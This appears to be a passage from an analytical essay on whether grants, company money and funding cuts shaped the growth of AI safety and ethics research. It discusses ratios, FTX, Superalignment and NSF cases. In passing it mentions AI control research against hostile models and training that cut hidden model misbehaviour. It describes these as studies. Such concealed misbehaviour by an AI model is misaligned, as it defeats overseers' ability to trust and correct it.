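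European policy may soon allow the opposite test to the American one. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026) describes a shift in EU policy language from ethics and rights towards sovereignty and deregulation. If grants follow official language, the share of projects about trust should now fall. This will be hard to measure because the EU has no consistent method for tagging AI spending. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found that the European Commission had increased its funding of AI research without an overview of the results. Programmes once labelled "machine learning" or "computer vision" are also increasingly labelled just "AI", so a search for "AI" would show growth even if the research stayed the same, and the share about trust would appear to shrink.

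### Papers per dollar

A flat total can hide large movements between topics. A 2026 dataset on the history of AI safety, mostly in the narrow sense, allows a comparison topic by topic. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026 and includes 79 itemised grants worth $764 million. Its compiler assigned most of this money to research directions and searched for preprints on each direction by keyword. The comparison uses this ratio:

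gap = papers on the topic ÷ (grants for the topic × average papers per dollar).

A gap of 1 means that a topic has as many papers as expected from its grant money at the average rate. A higher gap means it has more papers than expected, and a lower gap means it has fewer.

| Topic | Grants | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | About $1 million in total | About 37 times as many papers as the grants predict |
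| Governance | From $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023 | Fewer papers than the grants predict |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) | $96.7 million, nearly all in 2024 and 2025 | Close to the average |

The compiler concludes that money and attention are systematically out of step, but for interpretability the figure mainly shows that the list of grants is incomplete. The listed grants come to about $850 for each of the 1,223 interpretability preprints the search found from 2020 to 2025, enough to pay a doctoral student for about a week. Other funders paid for nearly all of this research, most obviously universities and companies with interpretability teams, whose spending is not in the dataset's grant total.

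Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in 2025. The compiler records this investment but leaves it out of the ratio because investors, unlike donors, expect a return. Including it would cut interpretability's gap from 37 to about 0.8, turning the most neglected topic in the dataset into a slightly overfunded one. Goodfire will not spend all of the money on research, so 0.8 isn't accurate either. But donors can't rely on a measure that changes this much with one funding round to identify which topics are short of money.

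Keyword counts add more uncertainty. The first search for interpretability papers included the word "interpretability" on its own and caught many ordinary machine learning papers. Dropping that word cut the count severalfold, so the original search would have produced a gap several times larger than 37. CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, had the same problem on a larger scale. Its *Who Cares About Trust* searched for terms connected with trustworthy AI and matched 322,209 publications, or 14% of all AI papers. It used the matches only to find groups of related papers that deserved a closer look.

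Governance research looks overfunded because a search of preprints misses much of what it produces. Many governance researchers write for officials and publish their work as reports on their organizations' websites. CSET, which began in 2019 with a grant of $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, publishes most of its work this way.

The result for evaluations depends on how the compiler classified the new government institutes. Canada's and Australia's count as evaluations and account for $56 million of the $96.7 million. Britain's £100 million (about $125 million) for a very similar institute counts as field-building, a category for things such as training programmes and new organisations. Counting it as evaluations instead would more than double the topic's funding and push it well into the overfunded group. The dataset also enters these multi-year budgets in full when a government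 announces them.

A deeper objection is that the ratio treats an equal number of papers per dollar as normal, when some research costs more. Better data would not fix this. A team that tests whether a model can help people break into computer networks may need security specialists and months of work for one report, while a student can study the inside of a small model on a single graphics card. Topics would have very different ratios even if every funder had responded perfectly to researchers' interests.

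### Which came first?

A ratio of totals also doesn't show whether the money or the papers came first. One topic might receive $10 million in 2018 and have 100 papers published on it by 2021, while another has 100 papers by 2018 and receives $10 million in 2021. Both have the same ratio, but the money could have led to the papers only on the first topic.

Comparing the dataset's funding and papers by period gives some idea of which changed first, at least for the field as a whole. The preprints here come from one combined search that counts each paper once.

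| Years | Itemised grants | Safety preprints |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | About $59 million | 351 in 2021 |
| 2022–2023 | About $242 million | 1,317 |
| 2024–2025 | About $335 million | 6,004 |

Growth in preprints seems to match earlier growth in grants fairly well. From 2022–2023 to 2024–2025, preprints rose 4.6-fold while grants rose by 38%, but grants take a year or two to turn into papers. With a two-year delay, the relevant increase in grants is the earlier one, from $59 million to $242 million, or about fourfold.

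The agreement is unconvincing. About half of the $242 million appears to be the £100 million for Britain's institute, which spent it largely on testing models. Without that money, grants only doubled. Three periods are also too few to test the choice of a two-year delay, and someone who tries enough delays will usually find one that fits.

 Someone who tries enough different delays will usually find one that fits.

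A proper test of whether funding or research rose first would check, for each topic, whether unusually large rises in grants come before or after unusually large rises in papers. The dataset is too small for this. It has 79 grants for 18 research directions, or about four each, so most topics have no grants in most years. A single grant can also make up most of a year's funding. Open Philanthropy gave $43.2 million to technical safety in 2017, and $30 million of that was one grant to OpenAI.

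Whether research or funding came first seems to vary by topic. In evaluations, the work seems to have come first. Outside testers were already examining GPT-4 and Claude before release in 2022 and 2023, but the dataset has no grants for evaluations until 2024. General support for the testers' organisations probably funded this early work. Governments later founded institutes to do the same kind of testing.

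Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, before the increase in papers on AI control, meaning ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it is hostile. The grants may well have made the later work possible, but they can't have been offered for control research, which hardly existed yet. Redwood had a formal agenda for it only by 2023. The donors were backing a group of researchers, and the grants came to be seen as "control" money only in hindsight.

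### Whom the papers thank

Acknowledgements link funding to individual papers, which avoids some of these problems. Most papers list their authors' employers on the first page and thank funders near the end. The 2026 count of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS used both kinds of information. Its compilers searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then used a language model to check whether each match was an employer, a funder or a passing mention.

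About 600 papers had a link to an organization on the list. Open Philanthropy is named as a funder in 120 of them, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Google DeepMind employed at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

| | 2019 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a link to the list | 5 | 150 | 145 |
| Papers without one | 4 | 804 | 800 |
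| All safety papers with available text | 9 | 954 | 945 |

Papers without a link account for 800 of the 945 additional papers, or 85%. Only nine papers date from 2019, so the fall in the linked share, from 56% to 16%, is imprecise. But unlinked papers would still account for 84% to 85% of the growth if all nine had been linked, or none of them. The compilers estimate that they missed around a tenth of the links to employers, and they could not retrieve 45 papers from 2026. Even if all 45 had a link, unlinked papers would account for about 81% of the growth.

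This is fairly strong evidence that safety organisations and donors did not directly pay for most of the new papers. It is much weaker evidence about funding in general, because the list covers only organisations and funders connected with safety. A professor with an ordinary government grant for machine learning, or a doctoral student on a university stipend, would normally appear in the unlinked group. General AI funding may have paid for many of these researchers' safety papers.

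The specialised funders could also have influenced papers that don't acknowledge them. Someone might learn the field on a paid fellowship and publish from a university two years later, or build on a free dataset that a donor's grant paid for. And a paper can acknowledge a funder that had no effect on its topic, for instance when a student chose safety before winning a scholarship.

The linked group also grew quickly, from five papers in 2019 to 150 in 2026. Its share of all papers the conferences accepted rose from about 0.2% to about 1.2%. Targeted money and company safety teams could therefore have raised safety's share several times over by themselves, but they can't directly account for its rise to 8.3%.

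The pattern is roughly what one would expect if a common cause, such as ChatGPT, had made researchers everywhere more interested in safety, and general budgets had funded most of the resulting work. Testing this explanation would require running the same search on papers about other topics at the same conferences, and comparing the later work of grant recipients with that of similar applicants who were turned down.

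### Why two rising lines prove so little

Any two things that grow steadily over the same decade have a correlation close to 1, the maximum. This is a problem for the simplest way to connect funding with research, which is to plot both by year and calculate how closely they move together.

If AI funding grew by 30% a year from 2015 to 2025 and oat milk sales grew by 50% a year, the correlation between them would be 0.99, mostly because both start low and end high. Safety papers growing at the same rate as oat milk sales would give the same correlation, whether the money paid for the papers, the papers attracted the money, or ChatGPT increased both. Eleven years of data contain far less independent evidence than eleven unrelated observations would, because each year's figure is mostly the previous year's figure plus some growth.

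Real series are less smooth, and their correlations can be very unstable. Between 2021 and 2025, the correlation between worldwide corporate investment in AI and the number of safety preprints is 0.73. Without 2025, when both jumped, it is −0.36, because investment fell from 2021 to 2023 while the preprint count more than doubled.

The standard remedy is to compare growth rates instead of levels. If funding matters, the number of papers should grow unusually fast a year or two after funding does. This comparison removes the shared upward trend but leaves little data. Eleven yearly totals give ten growth rates, and a two-year delay leaves eight pairs. With eight pairs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so even a fairly strong effect of funding could easily be missed.

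## What happened when money suddenly arrived or vanished

When funding suddenly arrives or disappears, any effect on research is easier to identify than when funding and research grow together for a decade. If a donor goes bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AI, and papers on the donor's favourite topic drop two years later, the bankruptcy is the likely cause.

Other things may still change around the same time. To allow for them, one needs a comparison group: people who resemble the affected researchers and live through the same events, but neither gain nor lose the money. Then

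effect of the money = (change among the affected) − (change in the comparison group).

Losing a grant can reduce researchers' output of safety papers even if that output rises afterward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some researchers publish 10 safety papers in the year before they lose a grant and 12 two years later, while similar researchers who kept their grants go from 10 to 18 because ChatGPT made safety popular. In that case, losing the grant reduced the first group's output that year by six papers.

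For a new grant programme, the best comparison group is usually the applicants who narrowly missed funding, since they also wanted to do the work. For a cut, it is researchers whose grants survived for reasons unrelated to their topic. Nobody seems to have made either comparison for the four events below.

### The first large call for safety research

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. More than 8,600 people signed it, and Elon Musk then promised $10 million. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". So the money came because some prominent researchers were already paying attention to AI safety.

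About 300 researchers and groups then asked the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for a total of $105 million. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists $7.1 million in awards to 37 winners, although the individual sums in it add up to $6.7 million. Nick Bostrom's new strategy centre at Oxford got $1.5 million, four grants paid for meetings and training, and 32 research projects got an average of $149,000 each for up to three years. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of the total because it thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover.

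Some winners were prominent AI researchers. Manuela Veloso, a past president of the main AI association, got $200,000 to work on systems that explain their decisions. Thomas Dietterich, then its president, got the same amount to work on systems that notice when they face something their designers never anticipated. Other winners already worked on safety. MIRI received $250,000, and Katja Grace's existing forecasting project, AI Impacts, received $49,310. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, expected that to pay for another year of work. Others had done related research under older names. André Platzer had spent years on mathematical proofs that software controlling physical machines is safe, and his grant was for making such proofs faster.

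The Future of Life Institute wanted to fund only work that would not otherwise happen. In its call for proposals, in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, it warned that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor candidate for funding from the NSF, the Pentagon's research agency or a company.

It seems to have partly succeeded. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) lists nine promising projects that probably would not have happened without the call, and four more that looked especially likely to help the field grow. Eight grants went to people in the effective altruism community who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. Some of the six policy and strategy projects might also have gone ahead. These are rough guesses by a funder that had helped pay for the projects and had not studied them in depth. If they are right,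 the money was decisive for perhaps a quarter to a third of the grants, and possibly more, since the update does not make this kind of judgment about at least ten projects.

Open Philanthropy also became more worried about relabelling. FLI's own list of 43 resulting papers gives some grounds for this. Several are clearly new safety work, such as a paper from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley on machines that learn what a person wants while working with them. But "Closing the gap between short and long xors for model counting" improves a technique for counting the solutions of logical formulas. Another entry is a technical report from 2013, two years before the grants.

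### Did the winners stay?

The Future of Life Institute ran a second grant round in 2018, and 181 teams asked for a total of $47 million, according to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019). Ten of them shared $2 million. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the ten. Only two of their leaders, Stefano Ermon and Owain Evans, had also led projects in 2015.

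This is weak evidence that the others left, because only about one team in 18 won in 2018, the round was narrower, and some earlier winners had found larger sums elsewhere. Russell, for example, got $342,727 from FLI in 2015. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave 16 times as much, $5,555,550 over five years, to start his Center for Human-Compatible AI. Two other FLI winners, Bart Selman and Michael Wellman, joined the centre as collaborators, according to Open Philanthropy.

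The winners who most clearly stayed, such as Russell, Evans and Paul Christiano, were already worried about advanced AI before the grants, and some received much more money afterwards. That fits the NIH evidence that a targeted grant's influence on what researchers study fades once it ends. But nobody has followed all 37 winners, so the rest may have left or found other funders.

The grants were also small, which should lower expectations. The money came to less than $24,000 per applicant, which gave an established professor little reason to change direction. The average project had around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. FLI had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this pressure on budgets drove away some strong applicants, including people working on deep learning,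 which soon came to dominate AI.

A fair test would compare the winners with similar rejected applicants, but the rejected proposals are confidential. About eight of the 37 winning projects were below the cut-off until Open Philanthropy added its money, so one could compare them with the proposals that fell just short. A smaller comparison could use proposals that impressed the same reviewer. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals. Ten of them reached the second round, and of those, four won grants and at least four lost.

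Even that comparison would miss part of the effect, because the call probably also influenced the unsuccessful applicants, who had spent weeks writing about safety. An NSF official also contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell persuaded the NSF to put similar language into one of its own calls. But within a year of the awards, researchers had founded OpenAI and published *Concrete Problems*, either of which could have drawn people to the field without FLI. Any effect of the grants was slow to reach the leading conferences, where papers on safety in the narrow sense were still rare in 2019.

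### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. The fund had announced about $160 million for causes that included AI and pandemics. Its named AI safety grants, all from between February and August 2022, came to $18.7 million, and a broader estimate is about $32 million. Some recipients later had to give money back.

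The loss of FTX's funding was serious. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave about $80 million for safety in 2022, so FTX supplied between a fifth and nearly a third of the three funders' total. FTX's collapse had nothing to do with the quality of safety research, which makes it a nearly ideal natural experiment, except that OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month.

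| Year | AI safety preprints | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | |
| 2022 | 427 | 22% |
| 2023 | 890 | 108% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 146% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 74% |

Growth in preprints sped up after FTX's money disappeared, but that does not mean the money had no effect. Some of the 2023 preprints probably came from projects FTX had already paid for, so most of the damage should appear in 2024 or later. Other funders also gave more in 2023.

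The loss might in any case be too small to see. The 2026 dataset on the history of AI safety lists $764 million in grants, and its preprint search found 7,672 papers from 2021 to 2025, or about one for every $100,000. This rate overstates how many papers the grants produced, since universities and companies paid for many of them. Even at that rate, another $32 million from FTX would have added only 320 preprints in 2024. The total would have been about 2,500 instead of 2,191, with growth of 182% instead of 146%, and a reader could not tell from the table which growth rate was normal.

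The yearly totals show that the field didn't depend on FTX so heavily that it would shrink without FTX's money, but they are consistent with a loss of several hundred papers.

Comparing recipients would be more informative. Researchers who depended on FTX and similar researchers who depended on Open Philanthropy were all working when ChatGPT was released, but only the first group lost its donor. The comparison would have to leave out organisations funded by both. Redwood Research, for example, received $6.6 million from FTX in July 2022, but Open Philanthropy gave it more than that in the same year and another $5.3 million the next. Someone living on a single FTX grant had no second donor, and a count of preprints would not show whether that person found other work in safety or left the field.

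### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, whose name is on one of the papers FLI lists from its 2015 grants. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power over the four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounds, because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had already secured. If the company's total grew tenfold by 2027, the promised fifth would amount to 2% of the new total. Still, it was a very large offer for a field in which a $149,000 grant had recently been normal.

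The team's best-known experiment, from December 2023, tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. The researchers used a small model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. With an extra training technique, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the small model. This kind of work requires access to the internals of a top model, which only a few companies could provide in 2023.

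Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. If that is right, the researchers had never received most of what they lost, and we can learn little from the case about how a fifth of a company's computing power affects safety research.

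The breakup of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024 offers some evidence of what specialists do when their employer stops supporting them. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to work on much the same problems, and several former colleagues also went there. Ilya Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired in April, later started an investment fund. Other members stayed at OpenAI and worked on interpretability or on monitoring what models write while they reason.

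OpenAI also kept working on these topics, but with more emphasis on present models than on the distant problem of supervising a superintelligence. In December 2024 it described a way to train models to reason about written safety rules before answering. In 2025 it worked with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, on training that cut hidden misbehaviour about 30-fold.

Closing the team didn't stop the work that needed suitable computers, because Anthropic had them too and wanted the people. If one company had controlled all such computers, the closure should have stopped that work. An academic group that lost its only access to a top model might have had to change topic.

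The closure is a poor natural experiment, however, because a shortage of computing power, a dispute about safety and a fight over who ran the company could each have led to it. OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders had left following months of conflict. Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Alignment researchers at Google DeepMind could serve as a comparison group for publications, but both groups are so small that one prolific author could determine the result.

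### The NSF terminations

On 18 April 2025 the director of the NSF issued a new statement of priorities, and the agency began ending grants that did not fit it. NSF (2025) lists diversity, environmental justice and misinformation among the affected subjects. Projects on AI literacy, deepfakes and bias in AI systems lost their funding, but NSF continued to list artificial intelligence itself as a priority. The case is unusually useful because support for part of AI ethics disappeared while support for AI in general continued.

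Hyrynsalmi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research*, give two totals for the cuts. One source lists about 2,000 disrupted grants and $697 million, and another lists more than 1,500 grants worth over $1 billion. The larger number of grants has the smaller dollar total, perhaps because one source counts only unspent money. Both totals cover all sciences, with no separate figure for AI ethics.

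One of the projects was GenderMag, a method for finding software features that work less well for some users than for others. NSF withdrew both of GenderMag's grants only a few weeks after approving its latest progress report, so poor results can't explain the decision. Researchers who turned to private foundations faced heavy competition. Proposals to the Spencer Foundation, which funds education research, increased fivefold.

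On 23 June 2025 a federal court in California ordered NSF to reinstate grants to University of California researchers that it had cancelled by form letter. By 30 June NSF was restoring 114 awards at 45 institutions, with their original end dates. The order accidentally created a very good comparison group, because whether researchers got their money back depended on their employer, which has little to do with how promising their research was. A University of California researcher and one in Michigan could lose similar grants in April for the same reason, but only the first would get the money back in June.

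Following both groups for a few years would show how losing the money affected them. The difference between them would probably understate the full effect of NSF's new policy, since both groups face the same rules when they next apply. The 114 awards may also include too few on AI ethics to estimate the effect on that field separately.

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have measured an effect on AI ethics research. Silva and Oduro found no sign of a fall in 2025, when fairness and privacy kept their usual shares of ethics papers. But authors had submitted most of that year's conference papers by the end of May, only weeks after the first terminations. Stanford HAI's count of American papers on responsible AI halved in 2025, but it has the same timing problem, and its country figures are erratic. Conference figures for 2026 and 2027 are the first that could show much.

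### A 10% fall in papers?

In software engineering, Hyrynsalmi and colleagues write that some researchers had to change direction to keep supporting their students. As evidence, they cite Google Scholar, where papers on diversity in the field fell from about 36,700 in 2024 to about 33,000 in 2025. That is a 10% drop, but there are good reasons to doubt that the cuts caused it.

The search looked for "software engineering" and any of the words "inclusion", "equity", "diversity" or "DEI" anywhere in the text. Literature reviews routinely describe their "inclusion criteria", and software testers write about the diversity of their test cases, so many of the 36,700 papers must have nothing to do with diversity among people.

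They ran the search on 3 January 2026. Google Scholar had by then had a full year to add late papers from 2024 and three days to add late papers from 2025. A comparison with all software engineering papers would correct for this:

corrected ratio = (33,000 ÷ 36,700) ÷ (all papers in 2025 ÷ all papers in 2024).

If the total had also fallen by 8% because of slow indexing, for example, the corrected fall would be about 2%. Hyrynsalmi and colleagues do not report the total.

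The grant cuts also don't match the drop in papers in size or timing. NSF ended at most about 2,000 grants across all sciences, while the search found 3,700 fewer software engineering papers. For the cuts to explain the drop, each cancelled grant, including those in biology and education, would have had to prevent nearly two of those papers within eight months. Growth had also slowed before the cuts, from 12% in 2023 to 2% in 2024.

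Even so, researchers who lost funding, as the GenderMag team did, may well have moved to other topics. The search counts papers and does not track whether researchers change topics, so the 10% is not an estimate of how many did.

Their account of a journal editor's request is more convincing evidence of pressure. European researchers had submitted a paper on diversity to an American software engineering journal. The editor cited a presidential order and asked them to soften the language, for instance by replacing "ensuring diversity" with "ensuring accuracy", although the order did not apply to what journals publish. The researchers refused and published elsewhere. This also complicates comparisons between American and European researchers, because the policy affected people who had no American grant to lose.

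### Research that went on under other words

Researchers can sometimes keep a grant by changing its wording. From March 2025, NIH staff had to ask for "DEI language" to be removed from grants that did not support diversity activities. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares the public summaries of 37,790 continuing NIH grants before and after this change.

Some summaries contained words from a list of 235 terms that NIH later used to screen applications. Within a year, 39.7% of these summaries had lost every such word, compared with 0.08% the year before.

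NIH uses software to sort grants into subjects by their text, so the edits to grant summaries changed its statistics. Among projects it had counted as minority health research, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries kept that label, compared with only 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. All of these projects still had their funding. In one set of NIH records, spending on minority health research fell by $554 million, and about a fifth of that drop came from projects that were still running but had lost the label.

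It is harder to establish whether the research itself changed. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped the name of a group. In 20, only the wording had changed, but in 49 the edit had also changed an aim, a treatment or something else the project meant to study. Researchers might state a new aim but carry on as before, so Xie and colleagues also checked registered clinical trials. Projects that dropped the name were about as likely as others to register a new trial naming the group (6.4% versus 6.2%). But 7 of their 45 existing trials removed the group from their eligibility rules, compared with 5 of 105 trials from projects whose summaries were unchanged. These numbers are too small to rule out either relabelling or real change.

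Rewording grants did not protect every topic. NIH terminated, at least temporarily, 46.7% of grants that named sexual and gender minorities, compared with 4.8% of all grants. The gap remained large among grants with similar numbers of listed words, which suggests that the subject itself was the target.

AI ethics research could also be renamed. NSF denies having a list of forbidden words, and it still allows studies of race or sex where these are essential to the research question. A researcher who tests whether face recognition works equally well for everyone can truthfully call this a study of accuracy or robustness. The same experiment would then drop out of a count of ethics papers and might be included in a broad count of safety papers. Misinformation research is harder to save by renaming, because NSF objects to its purpose. Deepfake research could be classed as either misinformation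 or security research, since a tool that detects forged videos is also a security tool.

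## Company money and company research

Technology companies can affect AI ethics and safety research by funding work at universities, employing researchers, and deciding which of those researchers' papers to publish. Studies often group grants and jobs together as "industry ties" and ignore publication decisions, although a company's power is very different in each case. An employer can close a whole team, as OpenAI did with Superalignment, while a company that gives a professor a grant can do little more than choose whom to fund and whether to renew. Withholding a paper leaves the research itself unchanged but limits what outsiders know about it.

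Employment is the easiest company tie to count, because authors nearly always list their employers, but some forget or omit their funders. Outsiders have no list of the papers that a company chose not to publish.

### Grants to universities

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) has the broadest count of company funding. It covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The data on who funded them is from Scopus, a database of research papers that takes this information mainly from acknowledgements.

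By this count, companies helped fund about 11% of papers in 2020, the peak year, and 9% in 2022. The growth before 2020 is less clear, because the abstract gives a share of under 2% in 2015 while the main text starts from 4% in 2016. By 2020, the share had grown more than fivefold from the first figure or less than threefold from the second. The count leaves out NeurIPS, which was missing from the database.

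The fall after 2020 does not necessarily mean fewer grants, because the conferences were growing. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies have been moving away from conferences, and mention Meta's LLaMA language model, whose technical report was released only as a preprint. But LLaMA was Meta's own research, not a grant to a university. A paper by company staff can also be counted if it names the company as a funder, so the 9% does not measure only what companies give to universities.

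| Who funded the paper (2018–2022) | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public agencies and non-profits | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| Nobody, as far as the records show | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Other researchers cite company-funded papers much more often, but this doesn't show that the money made the papers influential. Companies can choose to fund professors who are already successful. They also pay for tools that thousands of later authors cite, such as PyTorch, Meta's software for building neural networks. Funding also explains very little of the difference in citations between papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and take it to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is 1.8%.

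They also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of unfunded papers. These figures are easy to misread because the threshold for "high impact" differed between groups. Each percentage is the group's h-index (the largest number h for which the group has h papers with at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. The threshold was therefore 570 citations for company-funded papers but 893 for papers with public or non-profit money. A paper with 800 citations would have counted as high impact with company funding but not with government funding. The medians in the table are a safer way to compare the groups.

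The "insularity" in the title is also weaker than it sounds. Authors with company funding cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, but authors in the other two groups favoured papers from their own group even more.

Counts of company funding based on acknowledgements miss a lot of money. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched the acknowledgements of papers by purely academic teams at NeurIPS, ICML and the computer vision conference CVPR. About 15–20% of these papers named a company, though that may include thanks for a donated graphics card or an employee's comments. Only three of more than 10,000 papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

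Evidence from another field suggests that even these figures may be too low. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) compared public funding records with the CVs of academics who edit journals. The public records showed company money for only 14% of the years in which a CV listed it. AI researchers may name their funders more reliably, but nobody seems to have checked.

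Gnewuch and Ruas did not sort papers into ethics, safety and everything else, so their count can't show whether companies preferred to fund any of these. For ethics, at least, there is a smaller study of professors.

### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) studied tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Its name echoes Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit sympathetic scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants and awards from 14 large technology companies, and separately for past jobs and student funding. They counted a professor as working on AI ethics if he or she had published at least one paper on it between January 2015 and April 2020.

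| Professors whose funding sources were public | Had received a grant or award from one of the companies | Had any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with an AI ethics paper | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 58% for ethics is high, but the figure is the same for AI professors in general. Companies seem to have been funding AI professors, some of whom also wrote about ethics. There is no sign here that they sought out or avoided ethicists. The wider measure shows a gap, 97% against 88%, but the ethics group has only 33 people, so the gap amounts to three professors.

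The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate preference either way. The funding of another 16 ethics professors was unknown, so the true share at the four universities could be from 39% to 71%. Their computer science departments are among the richest in the world, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn that the results may not hold elsewhere.

The main objection is that a tie to a company does not show influence. The study records awards from any point in a career, so a professor who won a Google award for work on computer vision and wrote one paper on fairness counts as an ethicist with company money, even if the award had nothing to do with the paper or came after it.

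Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they cannot prove intent and that a past tie to a company need not harm a scholar's work. But they argue that companies can influence research without intending to. Professors need grants, so they will tend to propose work that a company would like, and years of friendly contact may lead them to see ethics the way companies do, as a set of technical problems with technical solutions.

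This could well be true, and Myers's results on NIH grants show that money for a named topic can move researchers towards it for a few years. Outsiders know how the tobacco industry chose which research to fund because lawsuits forced the companies to release their files. Lawyers at the industry's research council turned down proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous, and the council paid for work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets. But nobody has comparable files on how technology companies choose which professors to fund.

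The 58% figure therefore shows that companies had an opportunity to influence AI ethics, but it gives little evidence of whether they used it. Finding out would require comparing recipients with unsuccessful applicants.

### What company researchers write about

Companies have much more direct control over the people they employ. Between 2015 and 2019, according to Hagendorff and Meding, the share of conference papers that company staff wrote with academics rose by 3.6 percentage points a year. The share by company staff alone was stable, and the share by academics alone fell.

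Whether company researchers neglect ethics and safety depends on which study one reads.

| Study | Papers from | What it takes as a sign of interest | Companies compared with universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues | Up to August 2020 | Topics in the abstract | Less interest in social and ethical implications |
| Hagendorff and Meding | 2015–2019 | One relevant word anywhere in the paper | About the same |
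| *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* | 2010–2022 | Similarity to papers from ethics conferences | Most firms publish nothing, but three match elite universities |
| Strauss and colleagues, on safety and reliability | January 2020 to March 2025 | What the title and abstract are about | More (16% against 12%) |
| Strauss and colleagues, on high-risk uses of AI | The same | Keywords in the title or abstract | Less (4% against 6%) |

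Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, wanted to know whether companies were making the field less varied. They had an algorithm sort the abstracts of AI preprints into several hundred topics and then measured diversity in different ways. One of their measures can be written as

diversity = sum over all pairs of topics of (share of topic A × share of topic B × distance between A and B),

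where two topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper. If a field splits its work evenly between two topics, the product of the shares is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it puts 90% into one of them, the product falls to 0.09.

"A Narrowing of AI Research?" (2020) found that the thematic diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years, even though the number of papers was growing very fast. Research with company involvement was less diverse than academic research, and more influential. Company researchers specialised in deep learning, the training of large neural networks on huge amounts of data, and did less work on other methods, health, and the social and ethical implications of AI. This last finding is about shares of research output, so a company could publish more ethics papers than any university and still appear to neglect the subject.

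*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) reports that of 519 firms that had published AI papers, only 34.5% had published anything on responsible AI. But IBM, Google and Microsoft were among the leading producers of this research, on a level with elite universities, and half of the 50 most-cited conference papers on the subject had at least one company author. The study identified responsible AI papers using a program trained on papers from ethics conferences, so it probably missed most work on alignment.

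Hagendorff and Meding reached the most favourable conclusion about companies. They searched 10,772 papers for terms such as "privacy", "security" and "AI safety", and for the stems of "fairness", "transparency" and "ethics". The share of papers containing these terms differed by only 3.1 percentage points between companies and academia, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 6.0. They conclude that academics are not ethically superior to companies.

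Their search counts any paper with a single match, even if the match is in the title of a work in the bibliography. It would also count a computer vision paper about transparent objects or security cameras. The result shows that company researchers used this vocabulary about as often as academics did, which is compatible with Klinger and colleagues' finding that company researchers made ethics their subject less often.

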